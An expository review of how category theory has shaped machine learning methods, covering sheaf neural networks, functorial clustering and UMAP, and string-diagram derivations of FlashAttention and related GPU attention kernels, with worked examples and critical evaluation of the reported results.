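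Any graph gives a category whose objects are its nodes and edges, with an arrow from each node to each edge that touches it. A cellular sheaf is a functor from this category to vector spaces. It assigns a space, called a stalk, to every node and edge, and a matrix, called a restriction map, to every arrow. If we think of the nodes as people with private opinions, the restriction maps are the ways they express those opinions to each neighbour. Neighbours v and u with opinions x_v and x_u agree when F_v x_v = F_u x_u, where F_v and F_u are the restriction maps from v and u to the edge between them. They can agree even if x_v and x_u are different.

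The sheaf Laplacian L measures disagreement at each node:

(Lx)_v = sum over the edges at v of F_vᵀ(F_v x_v − F_u x_u).

Diffusion repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of Lx from x. It converges to the set of values closest to the starting point among those on which all neighbours agree. If every map is the identity, L is the ordinary graph Laplacian, and all the nodes in a connected graph end up with the same value.

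For example, if two nodes joined by an edge start with values 1 and −0.5, a single step of size ½ reaches the limit.

| | Both maps are 1 | Maps are 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values x | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Disagreement Lx | (1.5, −1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Limit x − ½Lx | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.75, −0.75) |

Ordinary diffusion makes the nodes' values identical. If the maps on an edge are 1 and −1, its two nodes agree when their values are opposite, so diffusion keeps those values different. Some choices of maps make diffusion erase the data. If every edge of a triangle requires opposite values, for example, only zeros satisfy all three edges, so diffusion drives every value to zero.

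Bodnar, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Sheaf Diffusion*, worked out which sheaves allow a linear classifier to separate the classes after infinitely long diffusion. Their results for connected graphs include:

- If each node has one number and the maps at both ends of every edge are equal, diffusion can't separate two classes of equal size when every edge connects one class to the other.
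- If the two maps can differ, some sheaf separates any two classes, for almost all starting values.
- With three or more classes, one number per node is never enough, but as many numbers as there are classes will do, even with diagonal matrices.
- With rotations and reflections as maps, two numbers per node can separate up to four classes, and four numbers up to eight.

These theorems guarantee less than they might seem to. To separate two classes, the proof gives the maps one sign for nodes in the first class and the opposite sign for nodes in the second, which requires already knowing each node's class. In the two-node example, the starting values affect only the size and overall sign of the result. Starting from (−0.5, 1) would give (−0.75, 0.75). A practical network has to learn suitable maps from the data, and Bodnar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not address generalisation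 to new data. They also note that GCNs with only a few layers can do well on heterophilic graphs, which is consistent with the theorems because those concern infinitely long diffusion.

All of this can be stated in linear algebra alone. In the category built from a graph, no two arrows can be composed unless one of them is an identity, so the rule that functors preserve composition places no constraint on the matrices. A cellular sheaf on a graph is therefore a free choice of one matrix for each end of each edge. As examples of what sheaves can represent, *Sheaf Neural Networks* (Hansen and Gebhart, 2020) lists signed graphs and two kinds of matrix-weighted Laplacian that others had already studied. Several earlier networks for heterophilic graphs also used negative edge weights, which act like the maps 1 and −1. Borgi, Severino and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sheaf-MPNN* that 15 kinds of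 sheaf network can be written as message passing with matrices on the edges, and released a software library based on this result. Sheaf theory led these researchers to a general family of networks and to the questions that the theorems answer, but they could have reached both in other ways.

### Testing sheaf networks

Hansen and Gebhart built the first sheaf network by hand for artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes, in which positive edges joined similar nodes and negative edges joined dissimilar ones. It clearly beat a GCN, which did only slightly better than chance. However, the sheaf network's restriction maps encoded the sign of each edge, while the GCN could not use the signs properly.

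Bodnar and colleagues made the method practical by training a small network to compute each restriction map from the features of the two nodes an edge joins. The table shows the average accuracy on their six most heterophilic datasets. The sheaf column gives the best of three versions, and the last column is for an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges.

| Dataset | Nodes | Sheaf network | Best rival | GCN | No edges |
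|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 183 | 85.95% | 84.86% | 55.14% | 80.81% |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 89.41% | 87.65% | 51.76% | 85.29% |
| Film | 7,600 | 37.81% | 37.54% | 27.32% | 36.53% |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 56.34% | 55.17% | 53.43% | 28.77% |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 68.68% | 71.14% | 64.82% | 46.21% |
| Cornell | 183 | 86.49% | 85.68% | 60.54% | 81.89% |

The sheaf network came first on five of the six datasets, but its margins over the best rival are small, and the rivals' scores came from earlier papers. On Texas, each test used only about 37 nodes, so the five-percentage-point lead over the network that ignores edges amounts to about two nodes per test.

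The datasets themselves have turned out to be unreliable. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues found in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023) that some contain duplicate nodes, and that removing these strongly affects the results. They also found that standard graph networks almost always beat specialised ones on a new set of heterophilic graphs. *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2024) lists poor tuning among the common flaws in this area. In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (2024), well-tuned classic networks came first on 17 of 18 datasets, including five of six heterophilic ones. They were compared with graph transformers, so the result shows how much tuning matters but is not direct evidence against sheaf networks.

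Sheaf researchers have been slow to change their benchmarks. *Polynomial Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (2025) still reports results on the Texas graph. Its best listed score there was 89.74%, with a standard deviation of more than five percentage points. According to *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks* (2026), nearly all evaluations have used a fixed set of heterophilic graphs, and published results conflict on which type of restriction map works best.

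Other work tests more directly whether a sheaf network needs to learn its maps. *Sheaf Neural Networks with Connection Laplacians* (2022) computed them before training and still obtained good results with less computation. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues (2026) set every map to the identity, which removes what is distinctive about sheaves. According to *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?* (2026), this network matched several networks with learned maps on five heterophilic benchmarks.

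Some evidence also favours sheaves. In *Deep Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (2026), new versions of the sheaf network that use diagonal maps consistently beat the original, a graph attention network and a network without edges on heterophilic datasets. But the most consistent improvement came from replacing the Laplacian with a different operator, and beating these baselines does not show that the learned maps caused the improvement.

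*Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?* tested this same model on Minesweeper, a dataset in which the graph is a grid of 10,000 cells and the task is to predict which cells contain mines. Replacing the learned maps in a trained network with identity maps lowered its score by 0.371, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the trained network depended on them. But a network trained from scratch with identity maps scored higher than the full sheaf model.

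## Clustering and UMAP: a uniqueness theorem and a widely used algorithm

Graph neural networks, including the sheaf networks, take edges as part of their input data. But many datasets contain only points and the distances between them, so analysts have to look for structure. Clustering sorts the points into groups, and dimension reduction plots points with thousands of measurements each in two dimensions. Category theory has produced a theorem about clustering and helped inspire UMAP, one of the most popular dimension reduction algorithms.

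### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

A clustering scheme takes a finite set of points with a distance between each pair and divides the points into non-overlapping clusters. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered three simple properties that one might want a scheme to have:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the clusters.
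- Richness: for every way of dividing the points into clusters, some choice of distances produces it.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between clusters does not change the clusters.

No scheme for two or more points has all three properties. By richness, some distances d₁ put every point in its own cluster, and other distances d₂ put all the points in one cluster. If we multiply d₂ by a large enough number, every distance becomes greater than the corresponding distance in d₁. By scale invariance, the result is still one cluster. But every distance in d₁ is between clusters, and the new distances only stretch them, so by consistency every point should still be in its own cluster.

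Practical methods therefore have to give up at least one property. Kleinberg used weaker versions of the properties to study the trade-offs in common methods.

### Single linkage as the only functor

Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Classifying Clustering Schemes*, required functoriality instead and found exactly one scheme. In their input category, the objects are finite sets of points with distances, and an arrow is a function that never increases a distance. Such a function can move points closer together, merge them, or place them among additional points. In the output category, the objects are sets divided into clusters, and an arrow is a function that keeps points from the same cluster together. A scheme is functorial if every arrow between inputs is also an arrow between the resulting outputs. Under a functorial scheme, moving points closer together, merging them or adding new ones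 never splits a cluster.

The theorem also requires a threshold δ such that, when a dataset has only two points, the scheme puts them in one cluster if they are at most δ apart and in separate clusters otherwise. The only functorial scheme that meets this condition is single linkage, an old method that links any two points at most δ apart and makes each connected group a cluster.

For example, take the points 0, 1 and 2.5 on a line, with a threshold of 1.2. Single linkage links 0 and 1, which are 1 apart, and leaves 2.5 on its own, since its nearest neighbour is 1.5 away. The proof shows that every functorial scheme with this threshold gives the same answer:

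1. Take two points that are 1.2 apart, which the scheme puts in one cluster. Send one to 0 and the other to 1. Their distance falls from 1.2 to 1, so this is an arrow, and 0 and 1 must share a cluster.
2. Take two points p and q that are 1.5 apart, which the scheme separates. Send 0 and 1 to p, and 2.5 to q. The distance between 0 and 1 falls to zero, the distance between 0 and 2.5 falls to 1.5, and the distance between 1 and 2.5 stays at 1.5, so this is also an arrow. If 2.5 shared a cluster with 0 or 1, p and q would have to share one too, but they don't.

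The theorem is compatible with Kleinberg's because single linkage with a fixed threshold is not scale invariant. Multiplying the points in the example by ten gives 0, 10 and 25, and a threshold of 1.2 leaves these in three clusters. Carlsson and Mémoli prove that any scale-invariant functorial scheme is trivial, meaning that it either always separates all the points or always puts them all in one cluster.

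Carlsson and Mémoli (2008), in *Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg*, had already proved a version without a fixed threshold, in which the scheme returns a tree that records the clusters at every threshold. In the example, the tree joins 0 and 1 at a threshold of 1 and adds 2.5 at 1.5. Multiplying the distances by ten stretches the tree but doesn't change its shape. Single linkage is again the only functor for which two points on their own merge exactly at the distance between them and no points merge below the smallest distance in the dataset.

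Two popular alternatives are not functorial. Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their furthest members, and average linkage takes the average over all pairs. Suppose A and B are 5 apart, B and C are 4 apart, and A and C are 3 apart. At a threshold of 3.2, both methods put A and C together. If A and B move to within 2 of each other and the other distances stay the same, both methods join A and B first. C is then too far from the new cluster to join it, so moving A and B closer has split the cluster that contained A and C.

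### Chaining and density

Practitioners still often avoid single linkage because of chaining. Suppose a line of stray points, spaced 1 apart, runs between two dense groups. With a threshold of 1.2, single linkage puts both groups and the line in one cluster, although most people would see two groups. Carlsson and Mémoli call single linkage "notorious" for ignoring density. They attribute part of the value of average and complete linkage to those methods' sensitivity to density, but also describe both methods as unstable.

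The theorem helps explain this weakness. An arrow can merge a dense group of points into one, so a functorial scheme cannot account for how many there were. If arrows are not allowed to merge points, other schemes become functorial too. One joins two points only if a chain of overlapping triples connects them, with the points in each triple all within δ of one another. This breaks up the line of stray points, because no three of them are within 1.2 of one another. The scheme resembles DBSCAN, an established density-based method. Carlsson and Mémoli prove that every member of a large family of such schemes, including this one, is equivalent to changing the distances and then applying single linkage.

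The uniqueness theorem is a guarantee, but it did not strictly need category theory. Nicholas Jardine and Robin Sibson had characterised single linkage differently in a 1971 book, and one could state and prove Carlsson and Mémoli's version using only the rule that shrinking distances never splits a cluster. Thinking in categories made it natural to vary the arrows and see which clustering schemes remain functorial. It also led to at least one later algorithm. *Rank-based linkage I* (2023) describes a hierarchical method for data made up of comparisons, such as which of two objects is closer to a third, and proves that the method is a functor.

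### How UMAP works

In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) also use arrows that never increase distances, and they note the similarity to Carlsson and Mémoli's work. UMAP stands for Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection. A manifold is a space that looks flat up close, such as the surface of a sphere, and UMAP assumes that the data lie on one. One test dataset has 26,774 gene measurements for each of 20,921 mouse cells, and UMAP tries to place these cells on a flat map so that similar cells are close together. The standard method for this at the time was t-SNE.

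UMAP begins by finding the k nearest neighbours of every point, where k is 15 by default. The theory assumes that the data are spread evenly over the manifold. Real data rarely are, so UMAP measures distance differently around each point to make the assumption approximately true. If ρ is the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, a neighbour at distance d gets the weight

exp(−(d − ρ)/σ),

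where UMAP chooses σ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. For example, with k = 3 and neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. Neighbours at distances 20, 30 and 40 would get the same weights, so UMAP treats dense and sparse regions alike.

These weights define a fuzzy simplicial set. A simplicial set describes a shape built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. In a fuzzy one, each piece also has a strength between 0 and 1. McInnes and colleagues adapted a pair of functors by David Spivak that translate between fuzzy simplicial sets and spaces with distances. One functor turns an edge of strength a into two points that are −log a apart. The other gives x and y an edge of strength a if some arrow sends those two points to x and y. This requires the distance d between x and y to be at most −log a, so the greatest possible strength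 is e⁻ᵈ. The first step of the clustering proof also sends a test pair into the data. UMAP's software keeps only the points and edges, so in practice the fuzzy simplicial set is a weighted graph.

Because each point has its own distances, the two ends of an edge can disagree about its strength. UMAP combines strengths a and b with a fuzzy union,

a + b − ab,

so 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9. If the strengths were the probabilities of two independent events, this would be the probability that at least one of them happens.

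UMAP then gives every point a starting position on the map. For each pair of points, let μ be the strength in the data and ν the strength on the map, which is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. The stated objective is to minimise the cross-entropy, which, apart from a constant, is

−sum over pairs of [μ log ν + (1 − μ) log(1 − ν)].

The first term pulls connected points together, and the second pushes points apart. For a pair with μ = 0.9, the sum of the two terms is smallest when ν is also 0.9, so a perfect map would reproduce every strength.

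Computing this sum over every pair would take too long on a large dataset, so UMAP uses random samples. It selects each edge with probability μ and pulls its two ends together. After each pull, it chooses a few points at random, five by default, and pushes one end of the edge away from them.

McInnes and colleagues found that UMAP was faster than t-SNE. UMAP took 87 seconds to map the 70,000 images in MNIST, compared with 1,450 seconds for a standard version of t-SNE and 292 seconds for an accelerated version. It also mapped three million word vectors in about 200 minutes, while t-SNE took several days.

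### The role of category theory in UMAP

Category theory motivates the middle of the algorithm, which converts local distances into edge strengths and combines them with a union. The other steps have different origins, including LargeVis, a 2016 method by Jian Tang and colleagues, and word2vec, a 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers.

| Choice in UMAP | Main motivation |
|---|---|
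| Separate distances around each point | Geometry, from the assumption of evenly spread data |
| Weights that add up to log₂ k | Experiments |
| Strength e⁻ᵈ for a distance d | Spivak's functors |
| Combining the local views by a fuzzy union | The theory of fuzzy simplicial sets |
| The formula a + b − ab for the union | Worked best in practice |
| Cross-entropy | A standard way to compare fuzzy sets |
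| Random sampling | LargeVis and word2vec |

Even the exponential is partly a choice. It comes from defining the length of an edge of strength a as −log a, but the same construction would work with other decreasing functions. McInnes and colleagues also point out that subtracting the distance to the nearest neighbour has a similar effect to a technique that John Lee and Michel Verleysen published in 2011.

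McInnes and colleagues give two arguments for the theory. First, they think a mathematical reason for choosing an objective is especially important when looking for structure in unlabelled data, because researchers have proposed so many objectives. Second, the theory suggests extensions. For records that mix numbers and categories, for example, one could build a fuzzy simplicial set for each type of data and take the intersection. They accept, however, that the algorithm "must ultimately be judged by its practical efficacy", and advise readers who don't know the mathematics to skip the theory. The project's README, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, also tells users they "don't need to worry about" the theory.

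### UMAP's true loss

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what the sampling does on average. The pulls have the intended strength, but the pushes are far too weak, because UMAP pushes a point only after sampling one of its edges, and then away from only a few of the n points in the dataset. In the stated loss, the push between points i and j has weight 1 − μ. In the loss that UMAP effectively minimises, the weight is

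(dᵢ + dⱼ)m/2n,

where m is the number of random points chosen after each pull, and dᵢ is the total strength of the edges at i, usually close to log₂ k. For MNIST with the default settings, this is about 0.0003. On a dataset of cells from the worm *C. elegans*, the stated weight averaged 0.9999, while the effective weight was never above 0.0043.

Strictly, the original sampling rule does not minimise any loss function. Damrich and Hamprecht get their formula by also moving the randomly chosen points, a small change that did not qualitatively change the maps.

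With so little repulsion, the best strength on the map is no longer μ but

μ/(μ + r),

where r is the weight of the push. Even with r = 0.0043, a strength of 0.9 in the data becomes a target of 0.995, and a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.96. UMAP therefore tries to place all neighbours very close together, and the carefully derived strengths make little difference to where they should end up. To test this, Damrich and Hamprecht reversed the order of the strengths in the worm data, so that each point's furthest neighbour had the strongest connection and its nearest the weakest. The map looked much the same, and they judged it slightly better.

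They also used UMAP to make a two-dimensional map of 1,000 points from a flat ring, starting from the points' original positions, which were already a correct map. UMAP shrank the width of the ring almost to nothing. The stated loss of this map was about 70,200, but a useless layout with all the points infinitely far apart had a lower loss, about 63,000. Minimising the stated loss exactly would therefore be a bad idea. Jan Niklas Böhm and colleagues had already tried in 2020 to minimise it without UMAP's sampling, and their points flew apart. McInnes and colleagues had instead warned that sampling could make maps worse on datasets with fewer than 500 points, and planned a slower, exact version for these.

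Several explanations of UMAP's success don't use category theory. Böhm and colleagues place UMAP and t-SNE on a spectrum of methods that differ mainly in how strongly they push points apart, and find that giving every edge the same strength hardly harms UMAP's results. Damrich and Hamprecht suggest that UMAP works well because its sampling happens to balance the total attraction and repulsion. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) relates t-SNE and UMAP through contrastive learning, in which a model learns to distinguish real pairs from random ones. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) explains the full algorithm before introducing its categorical theory.

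UMAP is a new algorithm that its inventors arrived at partly through category theory. But the parts that the theory motivates seem to matter least to its performance. Someone could plausibly have reached a similar method by modifying LargeVis, which already combined a neighbour graph with random sampling. The appendix to McInnes and colleagues' UMAP paper shows that the two methods have very similar objectives.

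### Use and disputes

Biologists adopted UMAP early, especially for single-cell data. In 2021, Damrich and Hamprecht wrote that it had replaced t-SNE as the leading method in many fields. *Topological Data Analysis in smart manufacturing* (2023) describes it as very successful inside and outside industry. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) ranks it among the most powerful methods for dimension reduction and repeats the claim that it preserves large-scale structure better than t-SNE.

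Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman dispute this claim. They attribute UMAP's advantage to its more informative starting positions, and show that t-SNE also captures more large-scale structure when it starts in a similar way. Ashwin Narayan and colleagues criticise UMAP for spreading out dense regions and shrinking sparse ones, which can make the size of a cluster on the map misleading. They propose an extra term in the loss to correct this.

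McInnes and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. They warned that the axes of the map have no specific meaning, that UMAP can find patterns in noise, and that other methods may capture large-scale structure better. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) repeats these warnings and recommends further warnings by the computational biologist Lior Pachter.

Shiebler (2020), in *Functorial Manifold Learning*, described UMAP and several older methods as functors that cluster data hierarchically and then turn the result into a loss to minimise. He also derived new algorithms that were competitive with the best existing ones in his experiments, but they have not replaced UMAP or t-SNE in everyday use.

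## String diagrams for attention and GPU code

The string diagrams described so far show which function a network computes. *FlashAttention on a Napkin* (Abbott and Zardini, 2024) uses them to work out how a graphics processor (GPU) can compute that function quickly. Its main example is attention, the operation in a transformer that compares inputs in pairs.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, attention uses three lists of d numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For each query, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values with these weights. If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys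 and values, the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ)V,

apart from a constant that scales the scores. With N tokens, the matrix of scores has N² entries.

### Slow and fast memory

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. Its processors can work on data only after the data reach the chip. Abbott and Zardini cite estimates that computing power grows about threefold every two years, while the speed of main memory grows 1.6-fold. Processors therefore spend more and more time waiting for data.

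A straightforward attention program writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes out the weights, and reads those back to multiply them by V. *GatedFWA* (2025) identifies this traffic as a main limit on speed. The matrices are also large. For 124,416 tokens, one matrix of 16-bit scores needs about 31 gigabytes.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, does all the steps in one pass. It loads a block of queries onto the chip, brings in the keys and values a block at a time, and keeps only running results. It never writes the N by N matrices to main memory, so its memory use grows in proportion to N instead of N². The output is the same apart from rounding. Abbott and Zardini say it runs about six times as fast as standard PyTorch code, and *GatedFWA* calls it the default in current language model software.

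The softmax seems to rule out this approach. The weight for a score sᵢ is e^sᵢ divided by the sum of e^sⱼ over all the scores, so no weight is final until the last score has arrived. Programs also subtract the largest score from every score first, which leaves the weights unchanged but keeps the exponentials from becoming too large to store. FlashAttention gets around both problems with an existing technique called online softmax, which keeps a running maximum and a running sum and corrects the sum whenever the maximum rises. Suppose the scores 1 and 2 arrive first, and then 3:

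1. After 1 and 2, the maximum is 2 and the sum is e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 0.368 + 1 = 1.368.
2. The score 3 raises the maximum by 1, so the program multiplies the old sum by e⁻¹, which gives 0.503.
3. The new score adds e⁰ = 1, so the sum is 1.503.

Computing the sum directly with a maximum of 3 gives e⁻² + e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 0.135 + 0.368 + 1 = 1.503, as expected.

The running total of the values needs the same correction. If the three values are 10, 20 and 30, the total after two scores is 0.368 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 23.68. The correction reduces this to 8.71, and adding the third value gives 38.71. Dividing by 1.503 gives an output of about 25.8, the same as ordinary softmax gives.

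### Axes as wires

Vincent Abbott introduced the diagrams this work uses in *Neural Circuit Diagrams* (2024). They have one wire for each axis of an array, so a table with q rows and x columns has two, labelled q and x. A dashed line separates one array from the next.

The separate wires show whether softmax makes each row or each column of a table add up to 1. The table's dimensions don't show this, because softmax turns a q by x table into another q by x table either way. In a neural circuit diagram, softmax is a triangle on the x wire, and the q wire passes over it, so the GPU applies softmax to each row separately. Programmers call this broadcasting, and Abbott and Zardini call it weaving.

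Weaving also builds larger operations from smaller ones. A dot product turns two lists of b numbers into one number. Weaving an axis a over the first list and an axis c over the second gives the dot product of every row with every column, which multiplies an a × b matrix by a b × c matrix. The diagram also shows which parts of the work are independent and can therefore run at the same time on a GPU.

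Abbott and Zardini add colours to show where the data are. In the simplest version, arrays in main memory are black and arrays on the chip are orange.

### Rules for tiling and streaming

Two rewriting rules change how the GPU does the work without changing the result. One of them, the rule for tiling, applies to any axis woven over an operation. The operation treats each position on that axis separately, so a programmer can cut the axis into groups and send each group to a different processor. In the diagram, only the label on the orange part of the wire changes, from the full length to the group size.

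Streaming feeds in the data along an axis in pieces. It requires a function f that accepts lists of any length and a second function B, called an accumulator, such that

B(f(x), y) = f(x followed by y).

A sum is a simple example, because one can add the new numbers to the old total. For attention, f returns the running maximum, the running sum and the running total of the values, and B makes the corrections shown in the worked example. Softmax alone doesn't benefit from streaming, because it returns a weight for every score, so its output grows with the input. Attention avoids this problem by combining the weights with the values as they arrive. The accumulator is closely related to the folds that Gavranović and colleagues used to describe recurrent networks, with the running results in place of the hidden state.

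Abbott and Zardini prove a fusion theorem, which says that a streamable operation stays streamable if one composes it with other operations or weaves it over more axes, provided that the streamed axis survives. Part of the proof uses the fact that weaving a composite over an axis is the same as weaving each part and then composing them, which is the functor law again. They derive FlashAttention in four steps:

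1. Show that softmax followed by the weighted sum of the values is streamable along the axis of keys.
2. Put the dot product of the query with each key in front. Each score depends on only one key, so the operation is still streamable.
3. Weave the result over all the queries and over the d numbers in each value.
4. Tile the axis of queries, so that each processor handles one group.

### Reading the cost off the diagram

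The diagram also gives a performance model. The amount of data transferred is the total size of the arrays that change colour, and the fast memory needed is at least the size of the largest orange column.

Suppose each group has g queries. A processor loads g queries and writes g outputs, which is 2gd numbers, and it loads all the keys and values, which is another 2Nd. There are N/g groups, so the total is

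2Nd + 2N²d/g.

With 8,192 tokens, d = 128 and groups of 256, this comes to about 69 million numbers. A program that writes both N by N matrices and reads them back transfers about 268 million numbers for those matrices alone.

Larger groups reduce the traffic, but the queries and outputs have to fit on the chip. If the chip can hold M numbers, g is at most about M/(2d), and the second term becomes 4N²d²/M. Doubling the fast memory halves this term, while the corresponding term for matrix multiplication shrinks only by a factor of √2. The model also predicts that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers can make attention up to four times as fast, because each number takes half as long to transfer and twice as many fit on the chip.

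This way of counting is much older than the diagrams. Alok Aggarwal and Jeffrey Vitter used a similar model for sorting in 1988, and *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?* (2024) applies one to attention. Abbott and Zardini say their abstract models give as much detail as the theorems in the original FlashAttention paper.

The derivation of FlashAttention is therefore a reformulation of an algorithm that Dao and colleagues had found by hand two years earlier. Abbott and Zardini point out that this discovery came five years after the transformer appeared, and argue that a systematic method could find such algorithms faster. Their derivation is short, but they already knew which operations to combine, and their first step already includes the hardest idea, the running maximum. Someone still has to find an accumulator before the fusion theorem can extend it to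 larger operations.

Category theory is also mostly implicit. *Neural Circuit Diagrams* leaves it out to reach more machine learning researchers, and Abbott and Zardini write that the categorical description "is not covered in this paper". Readers can follow the rules as facts about functions and arrays.

### A design for newer GPUs

Abbott and Zardini also tried to design a new attention kernel (a program that runs on a GPU) for a simplified version of NVIDIA's Hopper chips. They started from the diagram for FlashAttention, wrote out the loop, assigned each operation to a type of processor, added the hardware's restrictions on array sizes, and listed every variable that had to fit in memory.

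They then counted the clock cycles each thread needs for one pass through the loop: 2 to multiply queries by keys, about 4 for the exponentials, and 4 to multiply the weights by the values. Both multiplications use tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices, while the exponentials use a separate unit that can run at the same time. The tensor cores therefore set a minimum of 6 cycles, which corresponds to at most 1.32 quadrillion operations per second. In tests, FlashAttention-3, the hand-written version for Hopper, reached 0.74 quadrillion with 16-bit numbers and 1.2 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers. The new design uses both sizes.

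The figure of 1.32 quadrillion was calculated, not measured, and assumes that the tensor cores never wait and have no overhead. The diagrams also could not express how FlashAttention-3 manipulates data inside the tensor cores' registers, so the new design has to move more data through shared memory.

The analysis produced a testable explanation for FlashAttention-3's performance, which was 75% of the hardware's maximum with 16-bit numbers and 60% with 8-bit numbers. The model gives both percentages if the softmax step takes 66% longer than the basic cycle count implies. But Abbott and Zardini chose the 66% to fit results they already had. They suggest experiments to test it and mention another possible cause, the overhead of working with small blocks.

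### Spherical attention

The cycle counts suggested replacing the exponential altogether. Abbott, Kamiya and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Machine Learning Systems via Category Theory*, looked for a replacement that would still allow streaming. They proved that softmax can give way to any normalisation of the form

a₁(sᵢ)/b(Σⱼ a₂(sⱼ)),

where a₁, a₂ and b are ordinary functions of one number. The output then depends on just two running totals, one of a₁(sᵢ) times the values and one of a₂(sᵢ). Both are sums, so a program can compute them in pieces.

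They divided each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores, and called the result spherical attention. Scores of 3 and −4, for example, get weights of 3/5 and −4/5. The program needs no exponentials or running maximum. Unlike softmax, spherical attention allows negative weights. Abbott and colleagues proposed using it for gene regulatory networks, in which genes can increase or reduce each other's activity. In their model, each token is a gene, and the sign of a weight shows which effect one gene has on another.

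They wrote a kernel called FlashSign and timed it on an NVIDIA A100, a GPU from the generation before Hopper, using 16-bit numbers and d = 128. The table gives speeds for 5 of the 12 lengths they tested, in trillions of operations per second (the A100's maximum is 312).

| Tokens | PyTorch | FlashAttention-2 | FlashSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,824 | 50 | 126 | 89 |
| 41,472 | 57 | 201 | 195 |
| 55,296 | 57 | 210 | 179 |
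| 110,592 | 56 | 215 | 201 |
| 276,480 | out of memory | 218 | 206 |

FlashSign was up to 3.6 times as fast as PyTorch, but 3% to 29% slower than FlashAttention-2 at all 12 sequence lengths. This is a good result for a new kernel with little tuning, since FlashAttention-2 is highly optimised and moves some data between threads more efficiently. But it doesn't show that removing the exponential helps. FlashSign avoids that supposed bottleneck and was still slower, at lengths Abbott and colleagues had chosen to suit it. A fairer test would compare two equally tuned kernels that differ only in how they normalise the scores.

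The biological application is also untested. Abbott and colleagues ran their timings on random numbers and report no results from a model trained on gene data. They did check the kernel's arithmetic, and 99.7% of its outputs were within 0.01 of a more precise calculation.

Spherical attention, with its kernel, is a new algorithm, and the streaming theorem is a small new guarantee. The theorem passes the counterfactual test only weakly. The diagrams led Abbott and colleagues to ask which normalisations would work, but the proof only splits two sums, and a programmer who understood FlashAttention could have found it without the diagrams.

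### Testing attention variants

Researchers can also use diagrams to generate many designs. *On the Anatomy of Attention* (2024) identifies components that recur in different kinds of transformer and lists every way to combine up to five of them. Some combinations differ only in having redundant parameters, so the paper applies rewriting rules to simplify them. This leaves 14 distinct attention mechanisms, including the original mechanism and the linear transformer, a variant that needs less computation.

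In the experiment, the structure of the mechanism did not appear to affect performance on a representative task. One task isn't enough to show that structure never matters, and mechanisms that perform equally well may still differ greatly in speed. Inventing 14 variants by hand is easy, but the diagrams help ensure that the list is complete for the chosen components and contains no trivial duplicates.

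### A category of broadcasting

Abbott and Zardini's *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (April 2026) provides the data structure a computer needs to work with drawings of neural circuits, which are already precise enough for a person. It also includes the category theory that the earlier papers left out.

They begin with a category of data types, such as real numbers and integers, whose arrows may be random as well as deterministic. A second category has axes and their combinations as objects, and its arrows are maps between positions on those axes. Combining the two gives a category of arrays with two basic kinds of operation:

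- A batch lift applies one operation at every position on an axis. Softmax on each row of a table is an example.
- A reindexing copies, moves or drops entries according to a map between positions.

Convolution uses a reindexing to slide a window along an array. For a window of three entries and the array (4, 7, 1, 0, 2), the reindexing is the map (i, j) ↦ i + j, where i is the position of the window and j is the position inside it, both counted from 0. This produces the rows (4, 7, 1), (7, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2), and a learned linear layer then processes each row.

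Abbott and Zardini prove when a program may swap a lifted operation with a reindexing. The swap is always safe if the lifted operation is deterministic. For example, doubling every entry and then copying a row gives the same result as copying the row and then doubling. If the lifted operation is random, the swap is safe only if the reindexing makes no copies. Dropout, for instance, is a training technique that sets randomly chosen entries to zero. Copying a row after dropout gives two identical rows, but applying dropout after copying usually gives two different ones. The rule is a naturality condition, and for convolution it gives a short proof of equivariance to shifts.

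The paper comes with two software packages, pyncd in Python and tsncd in TypeScript. A user builds a model in Python by joining components, and the software works out which axes must match. It then lists the sizes the user still has to choose. It can convert the model to PyTorch code or send it to the TypeScript package, which draws the diagram.

Abbott and Zardini use the packages to describe the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight language model. The description includes the model's compressed attention, its encoding of token positions, and its mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks. This is good evidence that the notation can handle a real model. The test of the PyTorch code was much smaller, comparing one attention block with a hand-written version that had the same weights. The outputs were identical.

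The main contribution is notation and software, parts of which have close counterparts elsewhere. For example, JAX's vmap function already extends ordinary array functions over an extra axis. The advantage of the categorical version is that it keeps the whole model as an expression that software can inspect, rewrite, draw and compile.

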